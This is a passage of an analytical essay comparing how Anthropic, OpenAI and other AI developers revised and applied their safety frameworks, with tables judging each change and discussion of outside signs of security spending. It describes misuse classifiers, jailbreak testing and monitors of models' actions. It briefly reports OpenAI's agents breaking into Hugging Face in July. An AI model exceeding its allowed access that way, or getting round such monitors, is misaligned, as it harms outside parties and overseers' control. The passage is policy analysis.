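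This reason has some merit, but it only shows that the old promise was awkwardly phrased. An ASL originally described both a model and its protections, so it made sense to talk about an ASL-3 model. Since October 2024 the term has covered only the protections, and a model can need some of them without the others. For example, a model that could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher would need ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse. Anthropic could have reworded the promise to say it would publish tests for the next threshold in each field before reaching the current one.

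Anthropic was also less open about dropping this promise than about the insider exclusion. The changelog at the back of the policy mentions the change, under the heading "Iterative Commitment". Anthropic's update page summarises version 2.1 as a set of "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the one it replaced.

The protections for ASL-4 had a later deadline. In version 2.1, Anthropic committed to describing them before training or deploying any model that reached the relevant threshold, but it never published a full description. Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the urgency and focus of the work on ASL-3 disappeared when the company turned to ASL-4, whose goals seemed "daunting and abstract". He says staff felt they could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of resources, or improve security gradually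 and hope the requirements didn't apply soon. He attributes this to goals that were out of reach. But the goals were also vague, which was partly the company's own doing, and engineers can't plan for an unwritten standard the way they can for a limit on outgoing data.

### The end of the stop condition

Until February 2026, Anthropic had to hold back a model, or stop training others like it, if the required protections were late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on Anthropic's competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close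 to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay if a competitor that can't make that case is a few months behind.

For each capability threshold, the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the old requirements became recommendations. In 2025 Anthropic expected that a model able to help a state programme build novel weapons would need ASL-4 protections, including security against theft by states. For the nearest equivalent threshold, Anthropic itself now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Security at about RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders are recommendations for the industry. For the threshold on automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers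 show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This group includes the insiders Anthropic had removed from the scope of ASL-3 nine months earlier.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

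That admission matters because the old policy already covered this situation. Its escape clause let Anthropic lower its protections if rivals lacked similar ones, but only if Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invested significantly in persuading the US government to act. By rewriting the policy before the situation arose, Anthropic avoided having to make that acknowledgment. The new policy keeps a milder version of the duty. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish an analysis that covers its competitors and its own efforts to get regulation, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

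Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to use the clause, and he concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He decided against it because staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans, and because he expected the declaration to alarm nobody. Other developers would then have learned that they could scrap such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. He also thought a last-minute change would look much worse than a principled revision, and that the company might have to use the clause soon. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have protections that could withstand state attackers by then without something close to a pause.

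Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic also wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold for automated research. That threshold required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, so crossing it would not have stopped the company. The next threshold required security against attacks by states.

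### The charge of a broken promise

Habryka calls the rewrite "a meaningful breaking of a promise". In his comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he quotes an old exchange in which someone doubted that the RSP said when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that it plainly did. Hubinger now says his reply was correct because the text contained the conditions at the time, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. He adds that he always thought such policies depended on becoming regulation, but he now considers that extremely unlikely, which is why the new version relies on transparency instead.

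Hubinger is right about what the text contained. But the person asking presumably wanted to know what Anthropic would do, so it mattered a great deal whether the company would keep the text. Habryka says many people raised the worry at the time that it might not, and that Anthropic staff often dismissed this worry.

Habryka largely exempts Karnofsky, whom he considers clear and consistent. Other commenters point out that Karnofsky's earlier writing discussed escape clauses and presented regulation as the goal. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim, and that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to one. "Impression" is too weak a word, because in version 2.2 Anthropic introduces the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate protections. The escape clause is in a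 footnote on the thirteenth page, and readers who missed it would have taken the policy as a promise.

One commenter, who says this is a guess, suggests that Karnofsky may have wanted the old policy to threaten a pause because the threat was a useful forcing function, even if he didn't think Anthropic should pause alone. If the guess is right, the threat to pause was partly a bluff.

A bluff can mislead outsiders as well as motivate staff. Habryka recalls conversations with people who wanted the United States to reach powerful AI before China. When he objected that China would steal the weights, they replied that it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to being secure against that. If he remembers correctly, people used a security requirement that Anthropic never met as a reason to go faster. Another commenter took part in many discussions about funding this kind of security and never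 heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy, so the effect may not have been widespread.

### Thresholds that keep moving

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February 2026. It has kept its commitment to at least ASL-3 protections and has mostly changed the thresholds and the rules on reports and outside review.

In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic resolved an ambiguity in the threshold for automated research. The phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could have meant that researchers had become twice as productive, or that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast. Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to satisfy because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. The company added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best.

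In July Anthropic revised the same threshold again, in version 3.4. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of overall AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic would not count a case in which the pace holds steady but would have slowed badly without AI tools. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace and AI tools restored it, the tools would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but this would not meet the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady pace would not show, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

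Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The threshold originally covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. A model must now be more capable to reach it, able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, from the weapon's design through its release. But the weapon's potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far greater. An outsider can't tell whether the new threshold is harder to reach overall without knowing how Anthropic's models perform on its tests.

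These thresholds matter less than before because crossing one no longer halts anything unless one of the two situations involving competitors applies. The research threshold still determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, so raising it can postpone that review. In April, however, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand a review at any time.

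### Correction or retreat?

Companies need to amend their policies to fix early mistakes, so an amendment alone is little evidence that a company is weakening its commitments. Five features help to distinguish a correction from a weakening, though an honest company could fall short on any one of them.

A change just before a deadline is suspicious, but that is also when people read the text most closely and notice its errors. If there are several changes to compare, their direction is more useful evidence than their timing. Drafting errors should make a policy too lax about as often as too strict, so honest corrections should tighten some requirements and loosen others. Anthropic's changes do both, up to a point. It has tightened the rules on what it must publish and who may review it, but most of the loosening concerns what it must build and when it must stop.

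A company's stated reason for changing a required safeguard should be one that would have persuaded it even if the deadline had been a year away. Prior notice gives outsiders a chance to object before the change takes effect. In 2025, Anthropic's rule was to publish each new version of its safety framework before it took effect, with no minimum notice period. Since version 3.0, the rule has allowed Anthropic to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic released version 3.0 this way, although Karnofsky says he had privately shown previews to some people.

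The last feature is whether the company could have met the old standard. If it had kept a standard it couldn't meet, the company would only have breached it or pretended to meet it. But a company can always comply with a stop condition by stopping. Karnofsky argues that nobody could have built state-proof protections in two years, which means Anthropic would have had to pause, as its policy said it would. He doesn't think a pause would have been wise, which may be a good reason to drop the commitment but doesn't show that it was impossible to keep.

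| Change | Timing | Direction | Stated reason | Prior notice | Could Anthropic have met the old standard? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-compromised insiders left out of ASL-3 (2.2) | Eight days before launch | Slightly looser | Insider theft adds little to the risk | No minimum period | Doubtful | Correction, since the main text already left most of them out |
| Insiders with access to the weights left out of ASL-3 (2.2) | Eight days before launch | Looser | The same | No minimum period | Probably not by the launch date, on the strict reading | Retreat, though a limited one |
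| Promise to publish ASL-4 tests first (2.1) | 52 days before launch | Looser | Thresholds don't come in neat levels | In the changelog but not in the summary | Yes, at least with provisional tests | Retreat |
| Stop condition removed (3.0) | Up to two years before the higher thresholds, by the company's estimate | Much looser on stopping, stricter on reporting | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Private previews, then same-day publication | Yes, by pausing | Retreat, openly argued |
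| Threshold for automated research (3.1, 3.4) | As the lower threshold of the old policy became hard to rule out | Narrower | The wording missed the intended danger | No minimum period | Not applicable, since this is a trigger | Probably correction |
| Threshold for novel weapons (3.3) | Unclear without test results | Mixed | The wording should track the danger better | No minimum period | Not applicable | Probably correction |

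The conclusion about insiders with access is the least certain. If Karnofsky is right that the strict reading was unrealistic, Anthropic could have kept the old footnote and publicly said it fell short, as it did with its four smaller shortfalls in 2024. But this time, admitting a shortfall would have made the stop condition relevant.

Editing a footnote probably harmed Anthropic's reputation very little, and far less than version 3.0 did, which led to a public quarrel with people whose respect many of its staff value.

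Even so, a company that ignored its policy would have had no reason to edit a footnote in the week before a launch. Somebody at Anthropic had evidently compared the standard with the company's defences and thought the difference mattered. The old wording may also have had an effect before Anthropic removed it. Karnofsky thinks the looser standard probably didn't require egress limits, which are among the few controls that would slow down an engineer who already has access to the weights. If Anthropic began work on those limits because some of its staff read the old standard strictly, then the requirement led it to build something it might otherwise have put off, even though it never met the requirement and later withdrew it.

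## What other developers did under their own frameworks

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. It has since had to strengthen its protections under that framework, first for biology and then for cybersecurity. This makes it the closest comparison for Anthropic, though a similar company with no framework would be a better one.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

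Under its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI scored each model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards in place. The company could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and could further develop only those that scored "high" or below.

OpenAI replaced this scheme in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as the death of thousands of people. A "Critical" model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A model counts as High if it could help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, a threshold almost the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI can't release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must protect the model with suitable security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards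 during development, even if OpenAI never intends to sell it.

The framework doesn't say what the Critical safeguards are, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. Until OpenAI has specified them, it must "halt further development" of any Critical model, but it can end the halt by writing a standard that no outsider has to approve. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

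In another clause, which is closer to a forcing function, OpenAI says it will start work on the safeguards if a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI's reason for planning ahead is that reliable safeguards need much more coordination between departments than tests do, which resembles Karnofsky's account of the classifiers at Anthropic.

The 2025 rewrite loosened the framework in other places. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would rely on usage rules and investigations instead. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without thresholds. And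 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

The rewrite also added requirements. If OpenAI widely uses a model with High cybersecurity capability inside the company, it must have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, as well as against malicious users. It must also write reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, an idea OpenAI credits to Anthropic's RSP.

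### Biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, announced that the company was adding safeguards as its models improved in biology. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the High capability level. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and treated it as High.

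OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability under its framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. *ChatGPT agent*, the technical report for the launch, explains that OpenAI's earlier models were already on the verge of High. Each new model was only slightly more capable than the last, so models could cross the threshold through a series of small steps, none of which looked important. The report says that the decision to treat the model as High activated the framework's safeguards, so in this case OpenAI does attribute the safeguards to the framework.

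The safeguards included two monitors. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology and, if it is, passes it to a slower reasoning model, which judges whether the answer is safe to show. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of the biology content. The reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. Anthropic's researchers described a similar two-stage design in 2026. Either company may have learned from the other, or both may have wanted to avoid running a compute-heavy check on every conversation.

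Outsiders tested these safeguards before launch. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI says it patched them all. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three ways past some of its layers of protection but none past all of them. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed to resist biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI also had contractors with no background in biology answer questions about making two biological agents. The contractors did about as well with ChatGPT agent as without it, but the study was large enough to detect only a big difference.

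The report contains good evidence that OpenAI started early. The UK institute did its first tests on o3, a model OpenAI had not classified as High, with an earlier version of the safeguards. OpenAI was therefore already building and testing protections, as its new clause on early preparation required.

But OpenAI may still have been late. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI never explained why this did not count as meaningful help to a novice. If o3 had crossed the threshold, the High safeguards arrived about three months late. Nobody outside the company can settle this, because OpenAI has a lot of discretion in deciding what its test results mean.

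AI Lab Watch regards ChatGPT agent as the first case in which OpenAI's argument for safety depended on safeguards rather than on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to test and describe those safeguards. OpenAI said much less about security. Its High standard calls for practices such as strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and outside audits. Unlike ASL-3, the standard doesn't list the attackers its defences should stop. AI Lab Watch couldn't tell whether OpenAI was claiming to meet the standard, and considered such a claim almost impossible for an outsider to disprove.

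OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary classification, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

### Cybersecurity, from High to Critical

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's first model to rate High for cybersecurity, as Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reported. OpenAI built the model, GPT-5.3-Codex, for programming. The framework required High security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and, if staff used the model widely, safeguards against harmful behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI began piloting a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity work at the same time. It says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since, but it has not credited the framework for the February work as directly as it did for biology.

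The next step was much more disruptive. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It said the framework had guided it through earlier transitions, such as the one in biology, and that it was applying the same principle again.

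The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new requirements. That is consistent with the framework if those requirements were the missing standard, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether they were. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra might already have reached Critical, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described that update as still to come.

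The framework seems to have been better at slowing OpenAI down than at getting it to prepare early. OpenAI had known since April 2025 that it would need a Critical standard, but 16 months later, in August 2026, it was still defining the requirements while researchers waited. In biology, by contrast, it had been testing safeguards before it needed them. A company can't easily start early on requirements it hasn't defined, and Anthropic's work also lost focus when it turned to ASL-4, whose protections it had never fully described.

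OpenAI attributes its new controls both to the finding about Astra and to an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its account makes it possible to partly separate their effects. OpenAI requires monitoring of training and testing that involves reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rates High. After the finding of 7 August, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also required the strictest level of security for Astra and for all its other cyber-related work.

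The incident is a good explanation for the monitoring of both models, but the Critical finding better explains the extra monitoring of Astra. However, a company without a framework might also have monitored its most capable model more closely.

OpenAI reports that these controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long it took to bring the training runs up to the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". The requirements work like a release gate, but they apply inside the company and delay researchers instead of product teams.

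On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release, and that the company had delayed parts of both to build them. In tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and added monitors that stop the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. It limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defensive work later.

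In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient for release, 25 days after it first said that it could not rule out Critical capability. It may have moved quickly because the July incident had already prompted it to start much of the work, or because it had chosen a standard that it knew it could meet.

Still, OpenAI made a finding that delayed its own flagship model. Karnofsky worried that the threat of a pause pressures a company to find its models safe enough. OpenAI may have felt less of this pressure because it could end the halt itself, within weeks, by doing difficult but possible work. That would fit his view that achievable targets work better than ones out of reach, but a stop condition that a company can lift this way is less of a guarantee to outsiders.

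OpenAI has continued to tighten its safety practices. In August it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the breach. By November, OpenAI required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards to the July incident.

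### When the law asks for a framework too

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new rules in California and the European Union. It covers "harmful manipulation", much the same risk area that OpenAI had chosen to stop tracking under its voluntary framework 13 months earlier. Legal pressure led OpenAI to document the risk again, but judging by the document, this has not advanced the safeguards much. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

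OpenAI's voluntary framework also shaped its legal document. The document's top two levels for cyberattacks repeat the framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, and OpenAI (2026) says the framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. An observer in 2026 therefore can't treat the law and the framework as separate causes of OpenAI's safeguards. They are somewhat easier to separate for biology, because OpenAI activated its biology safeguards ten months before it published the legal document, although it may have anticipated the rules.

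According to the document, OpenAI also encrypts unreleased model weights, requires more than one person to approve access, keeps detailed logs, and runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections. Anthropic reported joint approval and limits on outgoing data under ASL-3, which is much more specific about theft than OpenAI's High standard. The details of either standard probably aren't the main reason the companies adopted similar controls, since the standards are quite different and both companies have valuable weights to protect.

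### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind ties its Frontier Safety Framework to Critical Capability Levels, its name for capability thresholds. In a September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened these levels' definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also said its standard approach to development includes applying safety and security measures before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026, it introduced another kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in some fields.

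Applying protections before a model reaches a threshold is good practice, but it makes the framework's effect harder to see. When Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections for one model and leaves a weaker one under ASL-2, outsiders can see what the framework changed. If a company routinely protects all its models, it is harder to tell whether the framework led to that practice or only describes it.

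Meta had published a framework by April 2025, when OpenAI said it had drawn on Meta's criteria in deciding which risks to track. But Meta has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, so it can't protect those models with classifiers or weight security. The important decision for such a developer is whether to release the weights, so when it built a classifier would reveal little about whether its framework worked.

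xAI, which makes the Grok models, is also among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared. In July 2025 AI Lab Watch judged OpenAI's testing and safeguards to be about as good as those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and better than those of every other AI company, which would include Meta and xAI. This is one analyst's overall impression. If it is right, publishing a framework is not enough to produce strong safeguards. But some of the weaker companies may have had less capable models, in which case their own rules might not yet have required anything more.

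### What the comparison shows about cause

Anthropic and OpenAI took the same step in biology within about two months of each other, which makes them the easiest pair to compare.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First framework | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| First stronger safeguards | May 2025, for Claude Opus 4 | July 2025, for ChatGPT agent |
| Time between them | 20 months | 19 months |
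| Security standard that applied | ASL-3, which names the attackers to stop | High, which lists practices to follow |
| Did the company say it met that standard? | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Outside tests of the misuse safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Outside confirmation of the security standard | None published, only general certifications | None published, only general audits and certifications |

Anthropic had its safeguards in place only about two months before OpenAI, although its plans for ASL-3 were much more specific than anything in OpenAI's framework. If more detailed frameworks led to earlier safeguards, the gap should have been larger, and even this gap may only reflect when each company had a model ready to launch. The similar dates suggest that the capability of the models set the timing. An if-then rule is supposed to tie safeguards to capability in this way, but a worried company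 would do the same without a rule.

Copying makes the comparison harder still. OpenAI borrowed part of its framework from Anthropic, and Anthropic's researchers had published their classifier method six months before ChatGPT agent came out. Suppose that without frameworks both companies would have built these safeguards in January 2026 (an invented date), but Anthropic's policy led it to build them eight months earlier, in May 2025, and OpenAI followed its example in July. Comparing the two companies would suggest an effect of two months, although the true effect on Anthropic was eight. But if staff at both companies were worried enough to act anyway, the dates could be the same and the true effect would be zero.

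The order in which OpenAI added safeguards in different fields is more informative. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it rated the model High in biology but not in cybersecurity, and the elaborate new safeguards were for biology. It gave its first High rating in cybersecurity seven months later, and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. If growth or general caution had driven these changes, safeguards in both fields should have advanced together. This evidence is limited, though, because the danger itself probably increased in the same order as the ratings.

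Persuasion could be a better test, because OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025 while its models continued to improve. If the framework was speeding up protective work, work on persuasion should have slowed after then compared with work on biology. OpenAI's staffing and project records from before and after the change would show whether it did.

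## Public signs of spending and staffing on security and safeguards

OpenAI's staffing records would show whether its work on persuasion slowed down, but they are private. Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can see when it advertises jobs, notice when senior staff change jobs, read its legal filings and test attacks on its public models. For most other measures, they rely on what the company chooses to publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies twice a year, says in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it cannot judge how much they invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it.

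### Headcount

The institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a figure, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic listed teams without numbers, and Google DeepMind gave no number either.

Anthropic has published the share of its employees who work on security or something close to it, which was about 8% in May 2024 and 5.2% a year later. Such a percentage alone cannot show a change in priority, because a security team can grow while its share of staff falls. For example, a hypothetical company with 500 employees and 8% of them in security has 40 security staff. If it grows to 5,000 employees over a few years and the share falls to 6%, it has 300, more than seven times as many.

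The number of security staff can also be misleading, because some security work grows with the company. Every employee has a laptop and an account that an attacker could take over. If one security worker can look after 50 employees, this work occupies 10 of the original 40 security staff and 100 of the later 300, leaving 30 and then 200 to protect the weights and everything else. If each worker can look after only 20 employees, it leaves 15 and then 50. The same growth in the team could therefore mean nearly seven times as many people for this remaining work, or little more than three times as many.

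Headcount is also a poor guide to how much a team can do, since software now does much of the checking. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes how the company monitors Claude for harmful actions when employees use it to write code. For more than 90% of employees, another model checks at least a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands, and raises about 10,000 flags a week. Further models discard common false alarms and summarise the rest. A researcher then reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. This work would appear in a headcount as one person or less, although the system covers most of the company.

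### Job advertisements and appointments

Job advertisements are more useful than headcounts for testing whether a framework sped up hiring, because outsiders can tell when a job was advertised. Anthropic has also sometimes announced its hiring plans. In May 2024 it said it was looking for a risk manager to develop more independent checks on how it carried out its policy. Its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included building an in-house security team with expertise in insider risk, incident response and defence against highly skilled attackers.

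Both statements came well before Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, as one would expect if the policy pushed the company to prepare sooner. But they are only plans, so they don't show whether the security team grew before the deadline.

Archived job advertisements could help to settle this. If a security post takes three months to fill and the new engineer needs another three to become useful, the company would have had to advertise by about November 2024 to help with a launch in May 2025. If advertisements for jobs securing model weights rose before then, and those for jobs protecting customer data didn't, that would be good evidence that the policy brought hiring forward. If advertisements for the model weight jobs rose only in the summer of 2025, the company probably met the standard with its existing staff, then hired to maintain it or to prepare for the next one.

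This test could still miss a lot. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and a "security engineer" may protect both model weights and customer data. A company can also reassign its existing engineers without advertising.

Senior appointments are even easier to observe but harder to interpret. OpenAI told the institute that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, had moved to its non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, as head of AI resilience. Choosing a co-founder suggests that OpenAI takes the subject seriously, but the move also removes him from the part of the organisation that builds and protects the models.

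### Budgets and stock-market filings

The foundation also has one of the few large budgets OpenAI has announced in this area. It has committed $25 billion to two causes, health and technical solutions for AI resilience, and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. In its answer to the institute, OpenAI did not say how the money is divided between the two. The resilience money supports work such as independent testing and new industry standards, so even with an exact figure, readers would learn little about what OpenAI spends on its own safeguards.

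Stock-market filings may become a better source. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a registration statement for a proposed public share offering. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A company with that much cash can afford a large security team, so if the team is too small, the more likely reasons are priorities or a shortage of qualified people.

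Spending on safeguards may go more to computing than to payroll. If classifiers and monitoring took up 1% of the $800 billion in computing commitments, they would cost $8 billion over the life of those commitments. A security team of 300 people at $1 million each (again, invented figures) would cost $300 million a year. Developers' estimates of computing overhead, such as OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the work it covers, may therefore be more informative than their headcounts.

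Filings are also biased. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its filing because it wants to sound like a normal company to investors. In its posts about the RSP, by contrast, Anthropic had reason to emphasise its effort. A figure for the cost of safeguards would be more credible if Anthropic gave it to both audiences than if it gave it to only one.

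### Certifications and bug bounties

An advantage of security certifications is that they involve an examination by someone outside the company. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with three common standards: SOC 2 Type 2, in which an auditor reports on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time; ISO 27001, which covers the management of information security; and ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems. Aligning with a standard is a weaker claim than holding a certificate, though Anthropic had also listed several certifications in May 2025.

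None of these standards sets a level of protection for model weights. A company with no limits on outbound data could still hold an ISO 27001 certificate if it had a sound process for identifying and managing its risks. Business customers also ask for such certificates, so a new one is weak evidence that a safety framework changed anything.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, are closer to a test of security and safeguards. OpenAI runs one through Bugcrowd, a company that organises them, and also gives grants for research on protecting AI systems. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its past safety targets, describes a bounty for jailbreak techniques. The institute credits Meta for bounties that cover catastrophic risks.

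The total a company pays out in bounties is ambiguous, because a large sum may mean that its product has many flaws or that it attracted unusually good testers. The reward on offer is more informative, especially if skilled people try for it and fail. In the first large test of its classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. By July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that finding one for Claude Fable 5 would cost at least $14,000. A professional who expected to spend that much would have little reason to compete for a $15,000 prize. As safeguards improve, a company has to raise its rewards to keep learning from skilled attackers, so rising rewards that nobody collects would be a fairly good public sign of progress. But a jailbreak bounty does not test whether an employee could copy the model's weights.

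### Published lists of controls

Anthropic has published more about its security controls than about what they cost. The February 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls, which outsiders can compare with the October 2024 plan.

Four of the ten were in the plan in much the same form: joint approval for access to the weights, a ban on unapproved software, hardware keys for logging in, and central monitoring of logs. Two more, separating sensitive networks from the rest and making privileged users confirm their identity every hour, develop ideas from the plan. Egress limits had already appeared in the May 2025 activation report.

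The other three controls have no close counterpart in the plan. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing the weights. Technical rules prevent anyone from saving the weights to cloud storage outside the secure area. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even those with valid credentials. This last control would hinder a gang that had stolen an engineer's login, because the gang couldn't use it from its own computers.

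These additions suggest that Anthropic kept working on weight security after it met the standard. However, the list covers only notable controls, and Anthropic may have had some of them for years. The list also omits the four planned items missing from the May 2025 report, such as prompt software updates. Companies tend to publish the controls that sound impressive, so such lists are least useful for checking the routine work that Karnofsky worried about.

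Outsiders also can't tell how strong each control is. Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary in May 2025. In February 2026 it wrote that they made theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, but it gave no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits had become stricter. A list of controls also may not show gaps in coverage, such as the contractors' unfiltered access to Claude.

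Companies have a legitimate reason to leave details out of public documents. Anthropic says it redacts the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers. All its full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so they could notice if the public one gave a false impression.

The most informative statements may be those that a company would rather not make. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the company's August report disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He counts this in Anthropic's favour, provided it has not left out the worst.

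### Outside ratings

Ratings combine many of these signs into a grade. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. This edition is easy to compare with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. AI Lab Watch (2025) rated companies separately on their preparation for "extreme security", though its scores date from July 2025.

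| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall, December 2025 | 2.67 (C+) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.08 (C) |
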